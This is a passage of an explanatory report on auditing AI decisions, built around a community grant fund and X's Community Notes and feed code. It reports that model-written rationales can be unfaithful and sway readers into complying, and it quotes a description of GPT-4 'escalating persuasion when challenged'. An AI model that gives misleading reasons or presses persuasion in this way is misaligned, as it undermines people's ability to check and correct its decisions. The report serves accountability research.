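A group that plans to apply again also needs to know what caused the decision. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* argues that using opaque algorithms for life-changing decisions can prevent people from shaping their lives according to their own goals. The stakes are lower for the tool library, but it would still waste money on rent if it signed a lease because of the letter when the real problem was how its application was written.

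A good justification is even less useful to members deciding whether to keep the model, because whatever actually drives the scores will also affect future applicants. If informal writing matters as much as it did in the Gemma models' loan decisions, about 40 of the next thousand groups that write informally will lose a grant because of it, though each may receive a letter citing a real weakness.

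## What besides reasons does an audit need?

To find out whether groups are losing grants because they write informally, an auditor needs far more than the letters the fund sent those groups. The auditor needs to know the model's inputs and outputs and what people did with the outputs, and should ideally be able to rerun the model.

### The record of one decision

Suppose the fund agrees to an audit of the tool library's refusal. The auditor should ask for everything in this table.

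| Item | Why the auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| Exact input | The library's lease may have been in an attachment that never reached the model |
| Instructions to the model | The prompt may define feasibility differently from the published rules |
| Model version | The supplier may have replaced the model halfway through the round |
| Sampling settings | These control how much chance enters the score |
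| Retrieved documents | The software may have fetched last year's scores or an old rulebook |
| Every output | A manager may have rerun the model until it gave a 4 |
| Human changes | A volunteer may have lowered a 5 to a 4 afterwards |
| Full set of cases | The fund may have picked out the cases that look good |

Many systems search a collection of files and add the passages they find to the prompt. The same search may return different passages a month later, so the fund has to save the retrieved passages themselves.

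An audit needs the full set of cases because genuine records can mislead if the fund chooses which ones to show. In the earlier example, the fund paid for 60 of 100 northern projects and 40 of 100 southern ones. If it gave the auditor 20 grants and 20 refusals from each side of the city, the success rate would appear to be 50% in both. It would help if the fund numbered applications as they arrived and told each group its number. If the numbers run to 200, the auditor should receive 200 records.

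### Rerunning Community Notes

The strongest check on a decision is to recompute it, because that doesn't depend on anyone's explanation. The best-known working example is Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X. Users write short notes that correct or add context to posts, other users rate the notes as helpful or not, and a published rule determines which notes everyone sees. X releases the code and, after 48 hours, the ratings (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026, *Gaming Consensus*).

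The rule doesn't count votes. It looks for notes that people who usually disagree both find helpful, and it works out who usually disagrees from the ratings alone. It predicts the rating that user *u* will give note *n* as

r(u, n) = μ + i(u) + i(n) + f(u) × f(n)

Here μ is the average rating, i(u) is how generously the user tends to rate, and i(n) is how helpful the note is after allowing for viewpoint. The two *f* values place the user and the note on a line that runs from one camp to the other. The software sets these numbers together to make the predicted ratings as close as possible to the actual ones, with a penalty that pulls the numbers towards zero. A note qualifies if i(n) exceeds a threshold, typically 0.40.

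Suppose 90 raters sit at +1 on the line and 10 at −1, the average rating is 0.5, and everyone is equally generous. If all 90 call a note helpful (a rating of 1) and all 10 call it unhelpful (0), the values i(n) = 0 and f(n) = 0.5 fit these ratings exactly, because they predict 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 for the raters at +1 and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for those at −1. The note therefore doesn't qualify, despite its 90% support. If all 100 raters call a second note helpful, the values i(n) = 0.5 and f(n) = 0 fit, so it qualifies. The penalty would lower these figures somewhat. The deployed system adds further models and checks.

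Outsiders have rerun X's rule for selecting notes. For *Request a Note* (2025), Chuai, Zhang and colleagues downloaded the public data in May 2025, with 1.8 million notes and about 150 million ratings, and their results matched X's for 99.7% of note statuses. Guessing that every note was waiting for more ratings could have matched most of them, because 88% of notes had that status in a similar dataset from that January. Still, a mismatch of 0.3% would be only about 5,400 notes, so the result is good evidence that X runs the code it publishes.

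Recomputation can also show what a rule misses even when it works as intended. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, refitted the basic model to 212.9 million ratings in about three hours on one graphics processor. They then added a second line of disagreement, which improved the model's predictions of ratings it had not been fitted to. The first line corresponded to left and right in politics, and they interpret the second as trust in institutions.

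They then looked at notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided raters politically. X published 71.5% of those that also caused little disagreement on the second line, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most. A system with one line records the second group as less helpful and does not record that people at one end of the second line support them. Some of these notes may really be less helpful, and Andreou and Sirivianos leave open whether X should publish them.

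The same data helped to show that X publishes fewer notes in small language communities mainly because they have too few raters, rather than because the rule treats them badly. When Andreou and Sirivianos held the number of ratings per note constant, the published share of Greek notes rose from 7.76% to 11.68%, above the global rate of 10.85%. Only Hindi stayed below the global rate.

Outsiders could not have learned any of this from a rationale published by X. But recomputation starts from the ratings, so it can't explain why somebody found a note helpful, just as recomputing the tool library's 5.7 can't explain the 4. It also relies on the data X publishes. If X deleted some ratings before running the rule and publishing the data, outsiders' results would still match X's.

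### X's recommender code

X has also released code for its "For You" feed, which chooses posts for each user, but outsiders can do much less with it. In the notes that accompany the 2026 version, X (2026) gives the final step as a weighted sum:

final score = Σ weight × P(action)

Each P is the predicted probability that the user will do something with the post, such as like it, reply to it or block its author. Blocking has a negative weight. The arithmetic is the same as the fund's, and anyone with the weights and probabilities could repeat it. But the probabilities come from a model based on Grok, the language model from X's sister company xAI. X says it has removed every hand-made factor and most rules of thumb, so nearly everything an auditor would want to question happens inside that model.

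X's January 2026 release of its algorithm left out the model, its training data and the weights. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, called the code "redacted" in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). Another researcher, Ruggero Lazzaroni, said that "we don't have the model that you need to run the algorithm".

In May, X added a small, trained two-layer model, which lets outsiders run the software from start to finish. This helps them learn how the parts fit together, but it won't reproduce the feed that a particular person saw.

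A much larger release followed in August. Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* cites a TechCrunch report that the code had grown 10 to 15 times and now included the parameters that weigh different signals. Outside specialists reviewed it before publication. X held back the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks its rules, to avoid helping people evade them. The article does not establish whether X also released the full production model, and without that model, knowing the signal weights is of limited use.

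X also began testing a page where selected users can see labels that may limit the reach of their accounts or posts. This page may be more useful than the code to someone whose posts have vanished from other people's feeds, because that person mainly wants to know which label the posts carry.

Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, show how to audit a release like this systematically. The 2025 version they studied had roughly 615,000 lines of code, too many to read in order. They began with the finished feed and traced each decision back to the code that produced it, first checking that the live system could reach that code. They could trace no further at 13 places where the code depended on a model, service, list or setting that X had not released.

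They sorted the components into four classes. The last column applies the classes to the fund.

| Class | What an auditor can see | Example at X | Equivalent at the fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Logic and settings | Formula that puts reputation on a scale of 0 to 100 | The weighted sum |
| II | Logic, without the settings in use | Reduction for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow | A pass mark that the manager can change |
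| III | Only that the software calls something else | Grok's annotations on posts | The model that gave the 4 |
| IV | Only a name | Internal list of "evergreen" content | A "priority groups" list nobody has published |

The parts that filter and rank posts fell into classes III and IV. The count of 13 applies to the 2025 code and may be quite different for the current version, but the method would work on any release. Without the check for live code, 36 references in leftover code from 2023 would have looked like further gaps.

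Bekavac and Mayer point out that outsiders can't confirm that published code is the code that runs. Community Notes largely avoids this problem because its inputs and results are public, so anyone can run the published code on the inputs and compare the results. Outsiders can't do this for a personal feed, because it depends on private behaviour and they have no copy of what the user was shown.

Elon Musk promised something closer to a solution in July. According to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026), he said X would release its code without exceptions after a security review and invite third parties to check that the running system matches it. The August release had exceptions, and the outside review before it covered the code, which is different from checking what runs on X's servers.

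### Why a rerun may give a different score

Even an auditor with the fund's complete record may rerun the model and get a 5. This needn't mean that the record is false.

A language model doesn't produce a score directly. It calculates a number *z* for each possible next token and turns these numbers into probabilities:

P(k) = exp(z(k) / T) / Σ exp(z(m) / T)

The software then picks a token at random according to these probabilities. T is a setting called temperature. Suppose that when T is 1, the probabilities are 60% for a 4 and 40% for a 5, as in the earlier example of repeated runs. Lowering T to 0.5 raises the probability of a 4 to 69%. As T approaches zero, that probability approaches 100%. An auditor who doesn't know the temperature can't tell whether a different score on a rerun is surprising.

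The operator can remove this kind of chance by always taking the most probable token, or by recording the starting number (the seed) of the random generator. Some variation may remain, because computers round their results and the order of a calculation affects the rounding. In a common number format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 is 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) is 0.6. A busy server may add numbers in a different order depending on how many other requests it is handling. The difference is tiny, but it can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards depends on that choice.

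Deterministic execution fixes the order of operations along with the software, hardware and settings, so the same input always gives the same output. The auditor can then confirm a recorded score of 4 with one rerun. Without deterministic execution, the auditor needs many reruns. A single 5 would prove nothing, but twenty in a row would be strong evidence that the model, the prompt or the application in the record is not the one the fund used.

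A deterministic model's scores are repeatable but no less arbitrary. If the model always takes the most probable token, it will give the tool library a 4 every time, and the score won't show how close it was to a 5. The fund would do better to run the model many times and use the average. With the probabilities above, that would be about 4.4, for a total of 5.82. The library would still miss out, but the result would no longer depend on the luck of one run.

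A fund that uses a commercial model can usually set the temperature, but it doesn't control the supplier's servers. With an open-weight model, the fund can keep a copy of the weights and run the model on servers it controls.

### Proving what ran

A complete record is worth little if the fund can rewrite it after a complaint. A cryptographic commitment prevents this cheaply:

1. The fund puts the prompt, the model version and the settings into a file and adds a long random number.
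2. It runs the file through a hash function, which produces a short string of characters. Changing even one letter of the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct another file with the same one.
3. It publishes the string before it opens any applications.
4. After a complaint, it gives the file to the auditor, who runs the same function and compares the strings.

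The random number stops people from guessing the score from its hash. A score from 0 to 10 has only eleven possible values, so without the random number anyone could hash all eleven and see which one matched.

The fund can commit to each application and its score in the same way. The tool library knows what it sent, so it can check that the fund recorded the right application. But a commitment shows only that a file hasn't changed, so the fund could still commit to one prompt and use another.

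A zero-knowledge proof closes that gap. The operator first commits to the model's parameters. It then runs the model on an application, and software translates every step of the calculation into equations. Finally, the operator produces a proof that it knows numbers satisfying all the equations and matching the commitment. The proof is called "zero-knowledge" because anyone can check it without seeing the parameters or the application.

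A valid proof shows that the committed model gave a 4 for that input, but not why it did. Including the published reason in the output doesn't help, because the proof would then also show only that the model wrote the sentence about premises, which nobody doubted.

The cost depends on the size of the model. Xia and colleagues collect these results from several teams:

- A proof for an image classifier with 15 million parameters took 88.3 seconds in an early system and 2.2 seconds in a later one.
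- A proof for a language model with 13 billion parameters took just under 15 minutes for a text of 2,048 tokens.
- With another system, a proof for a model with 8 billion parameters took 150 seconds per token.

At 15 minutes each, proofs for 60 applications would take 15 hours. Xia and colleagues consider such delays far too long for software that must respond within a second, but a grant fund that takes six weeks to decide could wait. But at 150 seconds per token, proving a 200-token rationale would take more than eight hours. These proofs cover individual runs and don't formally verify the whole model, which isn't yet feasible for a model this size.

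Other methods need less computation but give weaker assurance. One is to accept each result unless somebody challenges it within a set period and shows that a rerun gives a different result. A team has done this with a 7-billion-parameter model on ordinary computers. The method works if at least one honest person, who could be a fund's auditor, is checking and if honest reruns agree. The need for reruns to agree is another reason to want deterministic execution.

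The other method is to run the model inside a protected part of a chip, which certifies what program it ran. This method works with models of any size, and companies use it most, but everyone has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Attackers have found ways to extract information from one such design, Intel's SGX.

All of these require the cooperation of whoever runs the model. A fund that sends its applications to a commercial supplier can commit to its prompts, but only the supplier can prove which model it ran.

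### How much access an auditor needs

Most auditors of algorithms have had to work from the outside. Bekavac and Mayer cite a 2025 review of 176 audits, only one of which inspected source code directly. They note that outside methods can show how a system behaves but not why, and that other researchers want auditors to have access to a system's internals, code and documentation, and to details of how the operator uses it.

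The table shows what each level of access could establish about the tool library's 4.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Compare scores across all applications, for example by neighbourhood | Whether neighbourhood caused a difference or merely goes along with something else |
| Queries | Submit the application with and without a lease and compare the scores | Factors the auditor didn't think to change |
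| Internals | Alter a pattern inside the model and see whether the score moves | Most of the calculation, with current methods |
| Records and staff | Find discarded runs, changed prompts and overruled scores | How the model processed the text |

Queries combined with the records would settle most disputes over a single grant decision. Access to internals is costly, so it is worthwhile mainly when a supplier claims to have removed a bias or when many organisations depend on the same model.

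The auditor must query the fund's own system, with its prompt and retrieved documents, because asking the same model in a public chat window tests a different system. The auditor should also mix test applications in with real ones so that nobody can give them special treatment.

Davies and Bearman recommend letting qualified third parties see raw reasoning traces and details of the model's design to check developers' claims about their models. They argue that nobody can reproduce developers' faithfulness figures without the traces used to calculate them.

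### When explanations save an auditor work

An auditor who can query a system may still want its explanations, because one good explanation can replace many queries. How many it replaces depends on the kind of explanation and on the system's decision rule.

An auditor who can submit scores to the fund's formula and learn only whether the fund would pay can still work out the ratio of the weights. Starting from the tool library's scores of 7 for need, 4 for feasibility and 5 for reach, the auditor could raise one score at a time until the refusal turned into a grant. Need would have to rise by 0.6 to 7.6, feasibility by 1.0 to 5.0, and reach by 1.5 to 6.5. A factor with twice the weight needs half the rise, so the weights must be in the ratio 5 : 3 : 2. If the auditor finds each turning point by repeatedly halving the remaining range, ten submissions per factor, or thirty in all, give a precise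 answer.

One counterfactual could replace all thirty. If the fund reports the smallest combined change that would have reached the pass mark, measured as a straight-line distance, then the change in factor *j* is

d(j) = w(j) × (6.0 − 5.7) / Σ w²

This gives increases of 0.39, 0.24 and 0.16, again in the ratio 5:3:2. The shortest route to the pass mark always changes each factor in proportion to its weight.

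Other kinds of explanation save the auditor less work. The fund could truthfully say that any application with at least 8 for need and 7 for feasibility gets a grant, whatever its reach. This settles many cases at once, but not whether reach matters for applications like the tool library's. If the fund says that a 5 for feasibility would have been enough, the auditor learns one turning point but still has to find the other two.

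The large saving depends on strong assumptions. The rule has to be a weighted sum, the auditor has to know how the fund measures distance, and the fund has to report the shortest change honestly and include every factor. The auditor can check that the reported change works with one submission, but needs many more to check that no shorter change would work. The fund could also leave out a deduction for some neighbourhoods, just as the bank kept quiet about the applicant's sex, and the auditor would need paired tests to find it.

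None of this applies straightforwardly to a language model that reads free text, because there is no agreed way to measure the distance between two applications. An explanation is then mostly useful for choosing what to test first. If the model's stated reason is that the applicant has no premises, the auditor can begin by adding a lease to the application and checking whether the decision changes.

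### Privacy, gaming and cost

Grant applications may describe people's debts, illnesses or immigration problems, so the fund can't publish them unedited. Removing personal details would protect applicants, but it could also hide evidence the auditor needs. For example, an auditor can't discover that the model favours one side of the city without seeing applicants' addresses.

The usual answer is to give a few people confidential access. The EU's Digital Services Act already does this for very large platforms, as Bekavac and Mayer explain. Vetted researchers can obtain non-public data under formal controls, possibly including source code. For AI developers, Davies and Bearman suggest either evaluators who work inside the company or an independent verification organisation. A small fund could let an auditor work on the fund's computer and take away only counts and test results, and give each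 applicant its own complete record.

Publishing a system's details can also help people manipulate it. Selvam and colleagues used Community Notes' open code and data to show that coordinated users could get some weaker notes past the core part of the rule. They report that X has since deployed countermeasures. Several of these researchers work on Community Notes at xAI, so an outside test of the countermeasures would be welcome. But openness also let researchers find the weakness, and people who meant to exploit it might have found it anyway.

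To limit gaming, the fund can publish its criteria, its weights and a commitment to the prompt before the round, then release the prompt after the round closes. If applicants could exploit part of the prompt in the next round, the fund can show that part to the auditor without publishing it. X could likewise show an auditor the Grok systems it withholds from the public.

Cost is a fair objection for a fund that gives out small grants, but the auditor needn't examine everything. If a share *p* of the records is faulty, a random sample of *k* will include at least one faulty record with a probability of about

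1 − (1 − p)^k

If 5% of the records are faulty, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one faulty record. Checking the sample takes ten hours at ten minutes per record. The auditor has to draw the sample, and the members should choose the auditor, since a manager who picks both can arrange a favorable result. A sample this small would reveal missing prompts and altered scores, but it would probably miss a bias that changes 4 decisions in 100. To detect that kind of bias, the auditor should run the model on many altered applications.

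Rerunning the decision takes computer time rather than working hours, but the model must still exist. Suppliers of commercial models retire old versions, and after that nobody outside the company can rerun the decision, however good the fund's records are. Before setting the deadline for appeals, the fund should therefore ask how long its version will remain available.

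## How can community members evaluate a rationale?

Few people who receive a rationale will have an auditor's access. The tool library's members have the fund's letter, its rulebook, their own application and perhaps an evening to study them. Most would probably read the letter closely and decide whether it convinced them. Experiments on how people read machine-written reasons suggest that this is a weak test, and that members would learn more by using the letter to check or predict something.

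### Reading alone

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can tell which sentences in a reasoning trace influenced later ones. They took traces that two open-weight models had written for school maths problems, deleted one sentence at a time, and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If the later sentence changed in meaning, the deleted one had influenced it. They then showed 80 people with university degrees a later sentence and four earlier ones, and asked which of the four had influenced it.

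Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. The highest score was 48%. Participants with more education or AI experience did no better, and neither did those who spent longer on a question.

One problem concerned a man who runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The earlier sentence that mattered for the later sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters." was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." A reader would naturally pick the earlier sentence that repeats the 60-metre figure, but deleting it made no difference, presumably because the figure was still available to the model in the problem itself.

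Voting didn't help much. On half of the questions, at least half of the participants agreed on an answer, but that answer was right only 40% of the time (42% in the paper's abstract). So even if most people at a members' meeting agree on which part of a trace was decisive, they may well be wrong.

The experiment used easy maths problems and asked participants what led to one sentence in a model's reasoning trace, whereas a grant applicant wants to know what led to the score. Results also differed by model, with participants getting 38% right on DeepSeek-R1's traces and 21% on Qwen3's, which is worse than guessing.

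*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment that was much closer to the fund's work. At MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with a social purpose, 228 people screened 48 real entries, making 3,002 decisions in all. Some screeners worked alone, some saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or reject an entry, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale.

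Screeners with AI help were 19% more likely to agree with the model's recommendations, especially when the model recommended rejecting an entry. The rationales made screeners more compliant, but their decisions were no better than those of screeners who saw only the recommendation. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) quotes a newer version of the paper, in which the rationales "suppress productive overrides", or cases where a person rejects bad advice. Screeners who read the rationales turned down more entries that an independent expert panel would have let through.

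In the 2025 abstract, both groups with AI help did better than people working alone, whereas in the newer version only the bare recommendations improved decisions. Adding rationales to the recommendations did not improve decisions in either version.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), Marusich and colleagues found much the same on a different task. They asked 320 people to predict whether a student would pass a course, or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and three-quarters also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Explanations did not make people more accurate. Those who read a neutral one followed the model significantly more often than those who saw only its prediction, and much of the extra agreement seemed to come from cases where the model was wrong.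 A fund therefore can't solve the problem just by asking its model for plainer prose.

*From Text to Trust* (2025) also found, in a randomised experiment, that a language model's analysis of each factor in a case did not significantly improve people's decisions. DHInsights reports that explanations might have done more harm than good in some situations in a *Nature Medicine* study where doctors and laypeople judged pictures of skin lesions.

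### When explanations helped

Explanations sometimes help. Marusich and colleagues cite an experiment by Leichtmann and colleagues at a public art festival, in which explanations improved people's decisions in a mushroom-picking task. They also cite work by Martens and colleagues, who turned feature attributions into short stories. Readers understood the model's reasoning much better from the stories than from the raw numbers, but the stories didn't change how often they agreed with its decisions.

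Rationales may sway people more when the criteria are subjective. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2025), an earlier version of Lane and colleagues' paper on the MIT Solve experiment, separates objective criteria, which a screener could check against facts, from subjective ones. Rationales made screeners 12 percentage points more likely to follow the model's advice on subjective criteria and made no significant difference on objective ones. Experts were affected about as much as other screeners.

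When the model recommended rejecting an entry on objective grounds, screeners who clicked around more were more likely to overrule it, particularly if they had a rationale to read. A checkable reason may encourage people to check. But clicking was not randomly assigned, so people who already doubted the advice may have clicked more.

Members of the tool library can check the reason "no premises" against their lease, so it is much more useful to them than "the plan does not seem realistic", which they can only agree or disagree with.

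Publishing reasons may also help people see the fund's decisions as legitimate. In *Artificial intelligence, transparency, and public decision-making*, de Fine Licht and de Fine Licht (2020) argue that giving people justifications may be enough to achieve this, without opening up the whole process. They describe a British comedy sketch in which an official types in a claimant's details and announces "Computer says no." They point out that the scene would only become more absurd if the official turned the screen round to show an incomprehensible algorithm.

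The argument is conceptual and draws on earlier social science, so it doesn't measure how people react to AI rationales. It also concerns perceived legitimacy, and people can see a letter as legitimate even if it doesn't reflect the actual reasons for the decision.

### Checks that need no access to the model

Members can do several things with a rationale besides reading it. The table lists them roughly in order of cost.

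| Check | What members need | What it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Verify the facts | The letter and the application | A lease the model overlooked |
| Compare with the rules | The rulebook | A ground the rules don't allow |
| Compare with earlier decisions | Past scores and reasons | The same weakness treated differently |
| Predict new decisions | Another round of applications | A reason that doesn't carry over to similar cases |
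| Run paired tests | A way to submit altered applications | A hidden factor that somebody has thought of |
| Pool cases | Help from many applicants | A pattern that no single letter reveals |
| Track appeals | A log kept for months or years | The same mistake made repeatedly |

Suppose the fund's letter now explains that feasibility is low because the library has no premises, its budget leaves out insurance, and similar projects have struggled to find volunteers.

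The members can check the first two claims against their application in a few minutes, but they can't check the third because the letter doesn't name the projects. A language model can write such a sentence without having seen any similar projects, so the members should ask the fund which projects the letter refers to. If nobody can answer, the fund should withdraw the claim.

A true claim may still be irrelevant under the rules. For example, the rulebook may require insurance only from groups that lend power tools, and this library lends spades and hand saws. In that case, the fund should not have lowered the score because of insurance, even though the budget does leave it out. Members can also use the rulebook to recompute the total.

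Comparing the letter with earlier decisions takes longer. The members should find every past applicant without premises and look at its feasibility score, which is more informative than the final decision because a high score for need can make up for a low one elsewhere. If nine earlier groups had no premises and three of them scored 7, the members can ask what those three had that the library lacked. They should also look for groups that had premises and still scored 4, since these suggest that something other than a lack of premises can lead to that score.

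Such comparisons raise good questions but rarely settle them. Groups with premises tend to be older, and older groups may write better applications. If groups with premises score higher, community members can't tell from the records alone whether the premises or the writing made the difference.

A member who asks the model to defend its score, or argues with it, may end up more convinced without learning anything new about the decision. An MIT Sloan article quotes Hila Lifshitz, a professor at the University of Warwick, who describes systems like GPT-4 as "escalating persuasion when challenged". The same article recommends using separate models to criticise an AI's output. That could help members find weak claims to check, but a second model has no record of how the first one reached its score either.

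### Predicting the next decisions

Mayne and colleagues judged explanations by how much they helped other language models predict a model's decisions. A community can run a similar test with people.

Before the next round, the fund could give two panels of members the same 40 applications, along with the criteria, weights and past decisions. Only one panel would receive the past rationales. Before the fund announced any decisions, each panel would hand in a list of the applications it expected the fund to approve.

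Suppose the panel without rationales predicts 26 of the 40 decisions correctly, or 65%, and the panel with them predicts 30, or 75%. The rationales have closed 10 of the 35 percentage points between the first panel's score and a perfect one, or 29% of the gap. The first panel is essential because, if the fund approves most applications, anyone can score well by predicting approval every time. Without that panel for comparison, readers could wrongly attribute a high score to the rationales.

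Four extra correct predictions out of 40 could easily be luck, or one panel might have sharper members. The fund should swap the panels in the next round and add up the results over several rounds.

The choice of cases also matters. Mayne and colleagues took their closely matched cases from real data because altering cases artificially can produce implausible ones, such as patients with medically inconsistent records. Members could likewise look for past and new applications that are nearly alike.

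Community members should check ordinary factors as well as sensitive ones such as religion or neighbourhood. When the models in that study predicted people's incomes, a change in education made a badly misleading explanation about 1.4 times as likely, while changes in sex, race or age made little difference. The fund's rationales might similarly be least reliable about ordinary matters such as budgets and experience.

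A rationale can also predict decisions well without describing what caused them. If groups without premises usually write clumsy applications, "no premises" will predict low scores even if the model's scores depend only on the writing. The most informative cases are unusual ones, such as a well-written application from a group with no premises, and someone has to create them if none turn up.

### A paired test for the community fund

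Suppose some members suspect that the model favours long applications, and the fund lets them submit test cases to its system. They write a short and a long version of each of 100 past applications, keeping the facts the same. They submit both versions and count the flips, the pairs in which only one version wins a grant.

The earlier formula for finding a faulty record in a random sample also works for flips. If length flips a share *q* of all pairs, then for a 95% chance of seeing at least one flip, the number of pairs members need is

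n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q)

rounded up. If length flips 10% of pairs, 29 pairs are enough. At 5% they need 59, and at 1% they need 299. A handy approximation is to divide 3 by the share.

These numbers are reassuringly small, but they are useful only if the model gives the same application the same score every time. In an earlier example, the model gave the library a 4 for feasibility in 60% of runs and a 5 in the other 40%, and only the 5 won the grant. Two runs of the same application would then lead to different decisions 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the time. A member who submitted a short version and a long version would have almost an even chance of getting different decisions, even if length made no difference.

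Most applications are further from the pass mark, so decisions on them vary less. But if identical applications still got different decisions in 8% of pairs, a set of 29 pairs would have a 91% chance of including at least one such pair, even if no hidden factor affected the decisions.

Members should therefore begin by submitting every application twice, unchanged. If the decisions always match, a flip in the real test probably comes from the edit. If they don't match, members know roughly how many flips to expect from chance. Levy and colleagues avoided chance flips by making the models always choose the most probable next token, so only the deleted sentence could change the result. The fund could do the same for the test if its supplier allows it, but it should also test the settings it uses for real applications.

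Where chance plays a part, the direction of the flips matters more than their number, as in the earlier tests of loan and hiring decisions. Suppose the 100 pairs produce 18 flips, of which 14 favour the long version and 4 the short one. If length had no effect, this would be like tossing a coin 18 times and getting 14 heads. The chance of at least 14 heads is

(3,060 + 816 + 153 + 18 + 1) / 262,144 = 0.015

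where the numbers in brackets count the ways to get 14, 15, 16, 17 and 18 heads, and 262,144 is 2 to the power of 18. Members should double the result, because 14 flips in favour of short applications would have been just as surprising. This gives a *p*-value of about 0.03. Statisticians call the method a two-sided sign test. The 82 pairs without a flip play no part in it.

If length had no effect, about 3 tests in 100 would produce a split at least this uneven. This is fairly good evidence that length matters, though it doesn't mean there is a 97% chance that it does. On balance, roughly 14 − 4 = 10 applications in 100 won a grant because they were long.

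Members can go wrong here in several ways:

- They may test too many factors. With ten harmless factors and a cut-off of 0.05, the chance of at least one false alarm can be as high as 40%. Members should choose the main factor in advance, or repeat any surprising result on new applications.
- The long version may contain something new, such as a more detailed budget. Someone who doesn't know the purpose of the test should confirm that both versions state the same facts.
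- The model may react to any edit. Marusich and colleagues changed only the instruction about how to explain the prediction, and GPT-4o's predictions differed in 2 of 58 cases on one dataset and 3 of 58 on the other. A third version with the paragraphs in a different order would show how much a trivial change matters.
- They may use only borderline applications. These flip most easily, so they are good for detecting an effect, but they will exaggerate its size across a normal round.

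Detecting smaller effects takes far more pairs. Suppose the decision flips in favour of the long application in 8 pairs out of 100 and in favour of the short one in 4. The net effect is 4 in 100, about the size of several of the hidden influences that researchers found in loan and hiring decisions. Members would need about 570 pairs for an 80% chance of a *p*-value below 0.05. A computer can score that many overnight, and another model can write the long versions, but a person still has to check a good sample of the long versions.

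Members can test the stated reason in the same way. They could prepare four versions of the library's application: short or long, with or without a lease. If adding the lease raises the average score and adding length doesn't, the letter was a good guide to what to change. If only length raises it, the library should hold off on renting a space, at least until the fund fixes the model. If nothing changes the score, two defects may each be keeping it low, or a third factor that nobody has considered may be responsible.

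### Why comparing cases can expose a false reason

Many members will have no way to submit test cases. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) examines what someone in that position can learn from a decision and its explanation. It compares the decider to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but gives each of them another reason they are likely to accept, such as their shoes.

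The person at the door can check that they are wearing trainers and that a rule against trainers would keep them out. But they can't check whether the bouncer applies that rule to anyone else, so someone who has only their own explanation can't detect the lie.

Le Merrer and Trédan prove that a dishonest operator can always give a false explanation for a discriminatory decision. The operator makes the decision with its real rule, then invents a second rule that uses only permitted facts and gives the same result for that person. It presents the second rule as the explanation. Such a rule always exists because it only has to match the decision in a single case, and the operator can invent a different one for the next person.

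Comparing cases can reveal the trick. If neighbourhood affects the fund's decisions, there must be two possible applications that differ only in neighbourhood, one of which would win a grant while the other would not. A rule that ignores neighbourhood could not produce both results. If two applicants found that they were such a pair, they would know that the published reason for the refusal was incomplete or false, unless chance had played a part.

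However, groups with matching facts might never find each other. Suppose the model uses ten yes-or-no facts about each group, which can combine in 1,024 ways. Among 200 applicants there are 19,900 possible pairs, so if every combination were equally common, about 19 pairs would match exactly. With twenty facts there are more than a million combinations, and the chance of any match falls to about 2%. Real applicants are more alike than this assumes, but free text also contains far more than twenty facts.

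Le Merrer and Trédan conclude that an observer who compares several explanations is unlikely to catch a false one in practice. They recommend cryptographic proofs or organised groups of observers. Anti-discrimination groups already run paired tests on bouncers by sending several people who differ only in the feature suspected of affecting entry. Members who want to test a grant fund this way should get permission first, since invented applications waste reviewers' time and may break the rules.

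The proof assumes an unusually strict kind of explanation, in which the decision must follow whenever the stated reason applies. Most letters give vaguer explanations, which are even harder to prove false. If the fund says a lack of premises was "one of the main reasons" for a rejection, it can fund another group without premises and not contradict itself. The paper cites an earlier study of Facebook's explanations of why users saw particular adverts, which found them incomplete and potentially misleading.

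### Drivers who pooled their data

Pooling can also work without exact matches if enough people contribute. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) combined the records of 258 Uber drivers in the UK, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. The drivers obtained the records using their legal right to a copy of their personal data.

Uber used to take a fixed share of each fare, first 20% and later 25%. In early 2023 it introduced dynamic pricing in London, which varies the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately from trip to trip, partly based on factors Uber doesn't disclose. Drivers couldn't see in the app what the passenger had paid, and Uber barred them from asking. A spokesman said that Uber's share had "remained stable for many years".

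A driver who suspected otherwise had little evidence. The pooled records showed that Uber's median share rose in the year after dynamic pricing began, and on some trips its share reached 50%. Most drivers earned less per hour in real terms, although a few earned more. Drivers also spent more time waiting for work and could no longer predict a trip's pay well from similar past trips.

Binns and colleagues worked for two years with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that requests data on drivers' behalf. Each response typically contained 40 to 45 files, in formats that few drivers could have understood alone. The researchers built a tool to clean and join the files, and removed names and other direct identifiers before analysing them. Drivers also helped decide what to measure. Uber counts working time from when a driver accepts a trip, so the study also calculated hourly pay with waiting time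 included.

The 258 drivers were volunteers, and other things besides the pricing may have changed in 2023, so the study is better evidence of what happened to these drivers than of what caused it. It also doesn't show why the software set any particular fare. But the records came from Uber's own systems, so they are much harder to dismiss than anecdotes.

Smaller groups can do this too. *FairFare* (2025) describes how 45 American drivers shared data on 76,625 rides to support a campaign around a bill. On average, passengers paid $24.71, and drivers received $13.60 in base pay and $2.82 in tips.

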